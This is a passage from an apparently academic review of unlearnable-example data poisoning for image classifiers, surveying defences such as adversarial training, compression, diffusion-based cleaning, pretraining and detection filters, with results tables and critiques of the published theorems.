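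Training on adversarial examples undoes this poison, even though the poison can itself consist of adversarial examples. Fowl and colleagues point out that their poison is fixed, so a network only has to fit one altered version of each image. In adversarial training, the perturbation changes whenever the model does, so the network can't keep using it to predict the label.

The upper bound is useful only if it is low, and on hard data adversarial training may leave a high loss. PGD also only approximates the worst perturbation. Tao and colleagues leave to future theoretical work the question of whether success on the training images carries over to new ones.

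The theorem also limits how much harm a small poison can do undetected. If the victim's adversarial training covers every change the poisoner can make, a model that fails on the clean originals must have a high adversarial loss on the poisoned copies, and the victim can monitor that loss during training. FUSE held adversarially trained models to 10.8% accuracy, so either the training did not cover perturbations as large as the noise, or the training loss stayed high, or the models fitted the originals but failed on new images.

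### Budgets that are too small or too large

If the victim trains with a budget smaller than ε, the clean image may lie outside the region covered by training, so the inequality is no longer guaranteed. A budget larger than ε preserves the inequality, but the bound is looser than necessary and the model has to withstand larger changes than the poisoner made.

In practice the victim can get away with much less than ε. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images poisoned at 8/255, with several budgets for adversarial training. These are the clean test accuracies:

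| Victim's training budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Class-targeted adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% |

A training budget of 1/255 undoes the class-targeted poison almost completely, and half the poisoner's budget is enough for both poisons. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and the victim can succeed without recovering the clean image exactly, as long as she makes the poisoned pattern less reliable than the real content. In the Gaussian model, a training budget of 0.01, half the poisoner's, is enough to cancel the reversed features.

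Tao and colleagues found something similar when they measured perturbations by Euclidean length. The best training budget against poisons of length 0.5 was about 0.4 for class-wise perturbations computed on a model and 0.25 for sample-wise ones. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the damage from random class-wise noise.

Adversarial training must also permit the right kind of change. Tao and colleagues used images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Ordinary networks learned only the digits, and one network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 49.1% when the digits were random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on every pixel, and it didn't help. Tao and colleagues let the training attack change the digit completely but not the photograph, and accuracy with random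 digits rose to 91.2%. They had to know where the shortcut was, and a victim of invisible poison usually doesn't know this.

### What the recovery costs

Fowl and colleagues report that adversarial training reached 83.01% accuracy on their class-targeted poison at 8/255, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10. Nearly all of this gap arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. Tao and colleagues used adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and got 85.18% on clean data and between 82.84% and 86.74% on six different poisons. Two of the poisons gave slightly higher accuracy than clean data. Random noise within the same budget was much less effective, giving only 17.32% accuracy on the poison aimed at a wrong class.

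A faint pattern can be real evidence about an object, and adversarial training discards such evidence along with the poison. The loss of accuracy is greater on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite ImageNet figures in which adversarial training on unpoisoned data lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. The seven-step attack also requires eight gradient calculations per batch instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

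A lower budget reduces the loss of accuracy, as the 92.16% at 1/255 shows, but the victim has to find the right budget. Without clean test images, she can't tell which budget works best, and each attempt requires another full training run.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reduces computation by calculating the adversarial noise on a two-layer network, which is more than three times as fast as using a ResNet-18. It combines this noise with stronger random alterations of the images. Over eight poisons, the method averaged 84.0% accuracy, against 82.8% for adversarial training, but its results varied more, from 61.2% to 93.5%.

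Researchers who design poisons compare results in different ways, which can make a defence look worse than it is. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports that adversarial training on its poisoned data reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below ordinary training on clean data, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. But in experiments by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points even on unpoisoned data, so a good part of that gap is probably not due to the poison.

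### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

Fu and colleagues asked why error-minimizing noise fails here and found the answer in the training loss. The noise brings the loss close to zero, but the attack inside adversarial training raises it again, almost to the level of clean data. They therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss low even after such an attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta'_i\| \le \rho_a} L(\theta,\ x_i + \delta_i + \delta'_i,\ y_i)$$

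- $\delta_i$ is the owner's protective noise, with budget $\rho_u$.
- $\delta'_i$ is the change that the victim's adversarial training would make, with budget $\rho_a$.
- $\theta$ holds the parameters of the surrogate model.

The innermost step of the formula finds the worst change the victim's training could make. The next step chooses protective noise that keeps the loss low despite that change, and the outermost step trains the surrogate on the result. The owner's budget must be larger than the victim's, by the argument of Theorem 1 seen from the owner's side. If $\rho_u \le \rho_a$, the inner attack can set $\delta'_i = -\delta_i$ and restore the clean image, so no protective noise can push the loss below its clean value.

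The noise also has to still work after random crops and flips. Fu and colleagues therefore average the loss over such changes when computing the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. Without this step, noise designed for a training budget of 4/255 gave no protection, and a victim who trained at 2/255 reached 91.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the step, accuracy was 30.69%.

With the full method and a noise budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 48.16% accuracy after adversarial training at 4/255, compared with 88.62% on ordinary error-minimizing noise and 89.51% on clean data. The same noise is weaker against ordinary training, which reached 27.09%, compared with 13.20% on ordinary error-minimizing noise. The protection also depends on the architecture. DenseNet-121, another common network, reached 81.48% at 4/255, only 1.8 points below its accuracy on clean images.

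The owner can't keep the data useless to a victim if the noise must stay within a fixed limit on visibility. If the victim raises her adversarial training budget to 8/255, Theorem 1 covers her again, and the owner can respond only with larger noise. But training at that budget lowers her accuracy, to roughly 85% even on clean CIFAR-10, so robust noise still makes the data less valuable to her.

### Compression and greyscale

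Cleaning the images does not require changing the training method. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 poisons and found all vulnerable to simple compression, contrary to the common belief that no practical countermeasure existed.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely striped. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. At a low quality setting, this rounding removes most fine texture, including the poisoner's. Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness, which removes patterns that consist mainly of colour. According to *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, greyscale works well against poisons with low spatial frequencies, and JPEG against those with high ones.

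Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, compared these methods with their own, called AVATAR, which uses a diffusion model. The table gives clean test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after each treatment of the training images:

| Poison | No treatment | Greyscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50% | 92.89% | 84.99% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.85% | 92.09% | 84.65% | 90.95% |
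| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 7.86% | 9.57% | 83.44% | 90.71% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 20.50% | 75.84% | 83.66% | 88.49% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 10.82% | 57.13% | 69.03% | 85.69% |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.09% | 35.88% | 85.03% | 91.57% |

Converting images to greyscale removes almost all the damage from error-minimizing noise and lowers accuracy on clean data by less than two points, but it does almost nothing against adversarial examples. This fits the frequency tests on FUSE, in which error-minimizing noise survived a low-pass filter fairly well. A victim who doesn't know which poison is in the data can't rely on greyscale.

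JPEG compression is a safer choice because its results vary less, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by about ten points. It works least well against the synthetic noise, whose uniform patches are as large as a JPEG block and so contain little fine texture for compression to remove. It still recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to that noise. Robust error-minimizing noise, which takes a lot of computation to make resistant to adversarial training, is not especially resistant to compression.

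### Cleaning with a generative model

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. A developer trains it by adding noise to real pictures and teaching a network to reverse the process. Dolatabadi and colleagues use a finished diffusion model to clean a poisoned image:

1. Mix the image with random noise, up to a chosen step $t^*$ of the model's noising process.
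2. Run the model backwards from $t^*$ to zero, removing a little noise at each step.
3. Keep the original label and train an ordinary classifier on the cleaned images.

The first step is a single calculation:

$$\bar{x}_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\;\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the poisoned image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_{t^*}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The random noise drowns the faint poison, while the larger shapes remain. The model then fills in plausible detail from what it learned about ordinary pictures, and such detail has no reason to contain the poisoner's pattern. If $t^*$ is too small, some poison survives. If it is too large, the model may produce a picture of something else, which makes the label wrong.

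AVATAR averaged 89.3% accuracy over the seven poisons in the comparison, against 81.1% for JPEG. The victim cleans the data once and can then train any number of models normally, whereas adversarial training requires extra computation for every model. Results were weaker on the more difficult images of a 100-class ImageNet subset, where training on clean data gave 80.05% accuracy. Cleaning raised accuracy from 1.78% to 72.84% for ordinary error-minimizing noise, but accuracy after cleaning was only 39.79% for the robust version.

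A diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 has already seen the originals of the poisoned pictures, so it might simply reproduce them. To test for this, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained one on a separate part of the data and found no difference. They also used a model trained on small ImageNet pictures to clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers, with results close to those from matching data. A victim can therefore clean scraped pictures using a generative model of roughly similar ones, without having clean copies.

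Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting the noise needed for cleaning with the length of the poison. For an image with $d$ values, it requires

$$\tau \ge 2\log\frac{4d + 2\|\delta\|^2}{\mu\Delta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau \le \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

and then guarantees an expected squared error of at most $2(\mu+1)\Delta$ between the cleaned image and the original.

- $\tau$ is the step number $t^*$ multiplied by the amount of noise added at that step.
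- $\Delta$ is the average squared distance between the original and images from the diffusion model's source.
- $\mu$ is a positive constant.

The lower limit grows with $\|\delta\|$, so stronger poison needs more noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that no perturbation can be both invisible and protective, but this goes further than their theory justifies. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models normally use, a CIFAR-10 poison at 8/255 gives $2\|\delta\|^2$ of at most about 24, while $4d$ is 12,288, so the poison hardly moves the limit. A $t^*$ can also satisfy both limits only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$. The theory then guarantees only that the squared error per pixel value stays below a limit of more than 5.6. Since the squared difference between two values on this scale can never exceed 4, that guarantee is empty, and the case for AVATAR rests on its experiments.

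A variational auto-encoder can also clean images. It is an auto-encoder that adds some randomness to its short code, and a penalty during training limits how much information the code can carry. When the limit is tight, the code holds mostly shapes and large areas of colour, so faint patterns tend to disappear. Real detail disappears too, so the victim has to balance removing the poison against keeping detail, as she does when she chooses a JPEG quality.

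### Starting from a pretrained network

The experiments so far used victims that started from random parameters. Developers often start instead from a network that someone has already trained on a large collection, then continue training it on their own images, a step called fine-tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested what poison does to such networks. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its layers on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255:

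| Training images | Random start | ImageNet-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

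Transferable unlearnable examples did the second most damage to a randomly initialized network and almost none to the pretrained one, so results from one setting don't reliably predict results in the other. The size of each difference is less certain, because some figures in the first column exactly match those in the original papers and may come from different training recipes. The clean figure of 84.10% is also low for CIFAR-10, so the fine-tuning was probably far from ideal.

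Pretraining probably helps because a network relies on a shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the real content. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn edges, textures and shapes before it can recognize a horse, and the noise is much easier to learn. A pretrained network already computes such features, so fine-tuning only has to connect them to the labels.

Li and colleagues support this with two observations. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily. They also found that training on error-minimizing noise moved the parameters of a randomly initialized network only a little, but moved those of a pretrained network about as much as training on clean data did.

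The benefit of pretraining depends on the data used for it. With error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after house numbers. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on poisoned house numbers reached 37.55%, compared with 90.96% on clean ones, presumably because features for animals and vehicles help less with reading digits. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, resisted the poison better than convolutional networks, and their accuracy on transferable unlearnable examples stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10.

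### BAIT: noise that overrides the picture

Computing error-minimizing noise on a pretrained surrogate does little to fix the problem. When Li and colleagues tried it, the victim's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. The objective is too easy, because noise for the class "horse" has to lower the loss on pictures of horses, and a pretrained surrogate can achieve most of that reduction from the picture alone.

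BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) requires the "horse" noise to work on pictures of other things:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x^{i} + \delta^{j},\ y^{j}\big)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x^{i} + \delta^{i},\ y^{i}\big)\Big], \qquad i \neq j$$

- $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, and $y^i$ the label of that class.
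- $\delta^i$ is the noise shared by all images of class $i$, and $\delta^j$ the noise of a different class.

The right-hand part simulates the victim's training on correctly labeled images, each carrying its own class's noise. The left-hand part adds the noise of class $j$ to a picture of class $i$ and adjusts the noise until the model predicts $j$. If "horse" noise makes the model classify a picture of a ship as a horse, the noise has overridden the picture's content. Liu and colleagues used a similar swap to test finished poisons, and BAIT uses it as the training objective.

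An exact solution would need a full training run for every change to the noise, so the method looks one step ahead, as the generator of Feng and colleagues did:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and give the copy one training step on images with their own noise and correct labels.
2. Put noise from the wrong classes on the images, and change the noise to lower the copy's loss on those wrong labels.
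3. Give the surrogate itself a training step with the new noise, and return to step 1.

The wrong classes get harder as training proceeds. For the first 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, the target is the wrong class that the surrogate already finds most likely. For the next 30 it is a random wrong class, and for the last 30 the least likely one. With only the first stage, victims reached 23.68%. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%.

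BAIT also lowered the accuracy of other pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 to between 14.8% and 22.1% when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. BAIT noise computed on CIFAR-10 was also effective on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reduced a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 24.22%, compared with 51.98% for error-minimizing noise.

Heavy compression defeats it. Li and colleagues compressed the training images at different JPEG qualities before fine-tuning the ResNet-18:

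| JPEG quality | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82.64% | 68.22% | 15.91% |
| 50 | 80.03% | 69.91% | 17.12% |
| 30 | 77.77% | 73.47% | 20.41% |
| 20 | 75.64% | 74.18% | 27.48% |
| 10 | 73.95% | 74.46% | 68.08% |

At quality 10, a victim training on BAIT images is less than six points behind one training on equally compressed clean images. Li and colleagues object that such compression leaves obvious visual damage, but this matters little to a victim who wants the images only as training data. She does still end up 16 points below what uncompressed clean images would give her. BAIT also uses class-wise noise, the kind that orthogonal projection removed most completely in earlier tests, so it would be natural to try projection against it.

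### What a developer does anyway

Most victims won't suspect poison, so the defences that matter most in practice are the ones developers use for other reasons. Adversarial training isn't one of them, because few developers would give up ten points of accuracy without a specific threat in mind. Neither is cleaning with a diffusion model or compression at quality 10, which developers would use only as a deliberate defence.

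Randomly altering the training images is routine but offers little protection. Models trained on the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues reached 15.86% accuracy with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 8.11% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Mixup did better against error-minimizing noise in the tests of Dolatabadi and colleagues, but accuracy was 51.48%, still far too low for a usable model.

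Many developers keep the version of a model that scored best on held-out images. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that, when the training data was poisoned with class-targeted adversarial examples, the best version during training had 67.13% accuracy, compared with 7.86% at the end. With error-minimizing noise, the best version had only 27.23%. Like any early stopping, this method requires clean held-out images.

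A website that recompresses uploads may lightly compress images without the developer choosing to do so. In the tests on the pretrained ResNet-18, compression at quality 90 had little effect on most poisons, but it raised accuracy on game unlearnable examples from 23.17% to 60.94%. An owner who tests only uncompressed files could therefore badly overestimate how well her images are protected.

Pretraining is the most important of these habits because it is common, improves results on clean data and weakens most older poisons with no extra effort. BAIT shows that an owner can plan for pretraining, but only for pictures she hasn't released. Copies already scraped keep their old noise, and a developer can fine-tune a newer network on them at any time.

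## When only part of the data is altered: dilution, detection and guarantees

A developer who scrapes the web collects pictures from many owners, most of whom have not protected theirs. In most experiments, even a modest share of clean pictures is enough to train a usable model.

### Adding poisoned images to clean ones

Fowl and colleagues kept a share of the training images clean and poisoned the rest at 8/255. They then compared a model trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean part alone:

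| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 poisoned images reached 93.65% accuracy, but the clean images alone would have given 93.90%. The developer therefore gained nothing from the poisoned images, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the poison failed. When only 5,000 images were clean, adding the 45,000 poisoned ones raised accuracy by three percentage points.

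### Harming a model, or adding nothing to it

Liu and colleagues point out that some researchers want these poisons to push accuracy as low as possible, even below guessing, while others want the model to learn nothing useful from the protected images. For a mixture of clean and poisoned data, let A(C) be the accuracy from training on the clean part alone and A(C + P) the accuracy after adding the poisoned part. A saboteur needs A(C + P) to be lower than A(C), but an owner who only wants to deny a scraper any benefit is satisfied if the two are equal.

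The choice of standard changes which poison looks best. Liu and colleagues tested eight poisons on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 90.6% when half the images were clean. With a tenth of the images clean, the results spread out:

| Poison | Accuracy, all images altered | Accuracy, 90% altered |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 8.94% | 82.47% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples (TAP) | 19.11% | 80.40% |
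| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 79.55% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 76.97% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.82% | 70.37% |

Training on the clean tenth alone gave about 70% accuracy. Adding the images altered with SEP raised that by about 12 points, even though SEP does the most damage of these five methods when it covers all the data. Error-minimizing noise did the least damage at full coverage, but adding the images altered with it barely raised accuracy.

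A likely reason is that networks trained on adversarial examples learn useful features but associate them with the wrong classes, and a few thousand correctly labelled clean images may be enough to correct those associations. Networks trained on images with error-minimizing noise learn few useful features that clean images could help recover. A benchmark in which every image is altered is therefore a poor guide to choosing a poison for an owner who expects her images to be mixed with clean ones.

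### The theorem on partial perturbation

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of why clean images keep their value. Let p be the altered share of the training data. One training step then changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

$$L_c(\theta_{t+1}) - L_c(\theta_t) \;\approx\; -\alpha(1-p)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2 \;-\; \alpha p\,\big(\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_u\big)$$

- $L_c$ and $L_u$ are the average losses on the clean and the altered images.
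- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_u$ is positive when both sets of images push the parameters in similar directions, and zero when the directions are perpendicular.

The theorem assumes that the directions are perpendicular throughout training. The last term then vanishes, and the model learns from the clean images as if the altered ones were absent, but more slowly. With 90% of the data altered, each step makes a tenth of the usual progress.

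The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was between 0.62 and 0.73 in untrained networks. After one epoch it was above 0.99 for five of the eight poisons, and it wasn't near zero for all eight until the tenth epoch. So early in training, a network learns much the same thing from many altered images as from clean ones, which may explain the small gains in mixtures. The measurements also come from networks training on fully altered data, so they don't test the assumption in a mixture.

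The formula is useful even where the assumption fails, because it gives the condition for real harm. The altered images must push the parameters against the effect of the clean images, and strongly enough to outweigh it.

### Poison made for a mixture

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, designed an attack for this case. They argue that the usual two-level problem works against itself when the victim has clean data, since the poisoner tries to raise the loss on ordinary images while the victim's training lowers it on images from the same source. Their method, the parameter matching attack, gives the poison a different goal:

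1. Train a "destination" model on some clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels, which makes it perform badly.
2. Train another model on the same clean images plus the owner's images with their correct labels and current perturbations.
3. After each training step, adjust the perturbations to bring the second model's parameters closer to those of the destination model.

The quantity to minimize is

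$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

where $\theta^{\text{des}}$ stands for the destination model's parameters. Dividing by the length of that model's latest step keeps the measure informative late in training, when the steps become short. The owner doesn't know which clean images the victim has, so she uses similar ones from the same source. These are the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10, where clean training gives 94.2%:

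| Budget | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

The 60.2% accuracy reflects real harm from the altered images, since Fowl and colleagues got 87.90% by training on a clean fifth of the data alone. A larger perturbation budget does not explain the drop by itself, because seven older methods, all but one of them also at 25/255, left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% with 80% of the images altered.

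But a change of 25/255 is a tenth of the brightness range and three times the usual limit. Viewers who have been warned to expect changes often notice them at 8/255, so it is hard to accept Yu and Sakuma's claim that changes of 25/255 are imperceptible. Yu and Sakuma also say that at least 40% of the data must be altered for the method to be useful, which is far more than any single user contributes to a scraped collection.

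A developer can expose the attack by training a separate model on each data source and testing each model on clean images. This identified the poisoned source every time in Yu and Sakuma's experiments. They argue that the developer has still needed extra computation and cannot use that source's data, so an owner who only wanted to withhold their pictures has succeeded.

### Altering one whole class

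Altering a small share of the data can still do a lot of damage if that share includes every training example of one class. When Liu and colleagues altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the data, the model's predictions for birds became almost random, while its predictions for the other nine classes stayed accurate. Overall accuracy can fall by at most ten points in such a case, so a developer who checks only the average may think the model is only slightly weak.

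In face recognition, each class is one person. Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and average accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 16%. Someone with years of unprotected photographs already online is less well protected, because those photographs dilute the altered ones in her class.

### What a test set has to contain

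Neither high training accuracy nor high accuracy on a held-out part of the same data is evidence of a sound model, because the held-out images carry the same poison. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports that, across five poisons on CIFAR-10, accuracy was at least 99.98% on held-out poisoned images and between 10% and 15.3% on clean ones.

The test images therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as photographs that the developer takes and labels herself. A hundred would be enough to distinguish 94% accuracy from 10%, because the standard error is at most five points. Diluted poison is much harder to detect, because even with 10,000 test images and 94% accuracy, the standard error is 0.24 points, about as large as the drop in accuracy that Fowl and colleagues measured with 80% clean data. To find out whether a source contributes anything, the developer has to train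 with and without it and compare the results, preferably class by class.

### Testing a whole dataset for poison

Some detection methods need no clean images. The simplest one in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* trains a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect dataset and flags the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%, because such simple models can't fit unaltered photographs well. On clean CIFAR-10, the linear classifier reached 46.5% and the two-layer network 57.3%. On six poisoned versions, the linear classifier reached at least 78.5% and the two-layer network at least 97.5%. The two-layer network is the safer choice because on CIFAR-100 the linear classifier missed two of the six poisons, with accuracies of 37.4% and 40.3%, while the two-layer network reached more than 83% on all six.

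Another test in the same paper subtracts half the brightness range from every pixel in the training images. A ResNet-18 trains on the darkened images and then classifies held-out images at normal brightness. The shift greatly reduces what the network learns about objects but hardly affects what it learns about the poison. Clean CIFAR-10 gives 49% accuracy, and the poisoned versions give 98% to 100%.

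Poisoning is harder to detect when less of the data is altered. With 60% of the images altered, accuracy on the brightness test was between 73% and 79%, still above the 70% alarm level. With 40% altered, accuracy fell below that level for three of five poisons. The 70% level also suits only data that simple models classify poorly. Clean handwritten digits would set off a false alarm in the linear test, and the paper's checks for false alarms cover only three clean datasets.

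Strong random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts, can also hide the poison. With them, the two-layer network reached a training accuracy of 27.4% on clean CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on the version with error-minimizing noise. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving such changes out of the test.

### Finding the altered images

A developer with a mixed dataset would rather remove the bad images than discard everything. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, use the fact that networks learn shortcuts sooner than real content. When they trained a classifier on half of a mixed dataset, its accuracy on the unseen images with error-minimizing noise approached 100% within a handful of epochs, while accuracy on the unseen clean images rose slowly. Their method turns this gap into a filter:

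1. Train a classifier briefly on a random half of the images and test it on the other half.
2. Treat the images it gets wrong as clean. Give them new labels, so that a clean cat moves from "cat" to an extra class, "cat 2".
3. Add the relabelled images to the next round of training. The classifier learns to send other clean cats to "cat 2" as well, while the shortcut keeps poisoned cats in "cat".
4. Repeat until a round finds few new clean images, with an occasional pass to retrieve poisoned images filtered out by mistake.

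The extra classes matter most. Without them, the average error rate for error-minimizing noise rose from 4.5% to 11.1%. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images the full method correctly sorted into clean and altered. For comparison, the top row gives the accuracy of calling every image clean or every image altered, whichever is higher.

| Poison | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
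|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every image | 80.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| One altered pixel per image | 91.1% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.3% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| Synthetic noise | 79.3% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 79.4% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Autoregressive noise | 78.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |

The filter works well when most images are altered and the noise is simple. It fails on autoregressive noise at almost every proportion of altered images. When 20% of the images are altered, it does no better than the trivial baseline on three of the five poisons.

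Yu, Zheng and colleagues report the half total error rate, the average of two error rates, for which guessing gives 50%. For error-minimizing noise, it is 1.5% when 80% of the images are altered and 11.4% when 20% are. For autoregressive noise, it is 21.7% and 49.0%, respectively. These figures overstate how well the filter works. They fit the published accuracies if one rate is the share of clean images among those flagged and the other is the share of altered images among those passed. On that reading, the filter that scored 11.4% found only about one in six of the altered images.

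When only a small share of the images is altered, failing to detect them barely lowers the model's accuracy. Filtering helps more at higher shares. With 80% altered, models trained on the mixture averaged 87.5% accuracy across the five poisons. Cleaning every image with a diffusion model lowered this to 85.9%, because the cleaning also damages unaltered images, but cleaning only the flagged images raised it to 90.6%. With 60% altered, the gain was only 0.4 points.

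### A certified limit on accuracy

An owner might also worry that a cleverer trainer could get higher accuracy than the researchers measured. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, shows that a small change to the weights (parameters) of a network already trained on unlearnable data can restore its accuracy on clean images. The paper proposes an upper limit on accuracy, called certified learnability, that holds for a whole set of possible weights.

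The method is smoothing. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected data, adds random Gaussian noise to its weights many times, and measures the clean accuracy of each noisy copy. A standard property of Gaussian noise extends the result to nearby networks. If

$$\Pr\big[\text{acc}(\hat\theta + \nu) \le t\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right), \quad \text{then} \quad \Pr\big[\text{acc}(\hat\theta + u + \nu) \le t\big] \;\ge\; q \ \text{ whenever } \|u\| \le \eta.$$

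- $\hat\theta$ holds the surrogate's weights, and $\nu$ is the noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight.
- $u$ is the difference between the surrogate's weights and the trainer's, and $\eta$ the largest difference covered.
- $t$ is the accuracy limit, and $q$ the share of noisy copies that must respect it.

For q = 90% and η = σ, the right-hand side of the condition is Φ(1.28 + 1), or 98.9%. So if 98.9% of the surrogate's noisy copies have at most 20% accuracy, the same is true of at least 90% of the noisy copies of any network within distance σ of the surrogate.

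The limit holds only if the trainer's weights end up close to the surrogate's. A different architecture lies outside the certified set, and a network trained from another random start will usually be far from the surrogate. Certifying a larger distance quickly becomes impractical. For η = 4σ, no more than about one noisy copy in 16 million may exceed the limit, so the owner would have to test a huge number of copies. Adding more noise covers a greater distance, but the limit then applies to networks that the noise has damaged.

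The paper also designs perturbations that lower the certified limit by up to 18.9% on ImageNet compared with earlier methods. In slides for the conference talk, Wang (2025) listed a larger certified set and a tighter limit among the improvements still to make.

### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds whatever the trainer does, through the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach on a given source of data. They estimate it by letting the other images vote on each image's label:

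$$\hat p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\ y_j = c} s(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{j \ne i} s(x_i, x_j)}, \qquad \hat\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_c\ \hat p(c \mid x_i)$$

Here s is the similarity of two images, computed from their ResNet-18 features. An image whose nearest neighbours all share one label adds almost nothing to the estimate $\hat\beta$. Gradient steps within 8/255 then move images toward other classes to raise $\hat\beta$. On CIFAR-10, $\hat\beta$ rose from 5.7% to 24.5%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had 28.12% clean test accuracy.

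The theorem shows only that $\hat\beta$ will not fall if the steps are small enough, which would also be true if every image were left unchanged. A corollary extends this result to a mixture in which some images stay fixed. The proof also relies on a lemma for smooth functions, but the maximum in the formula has kinks, so it is not smooth.

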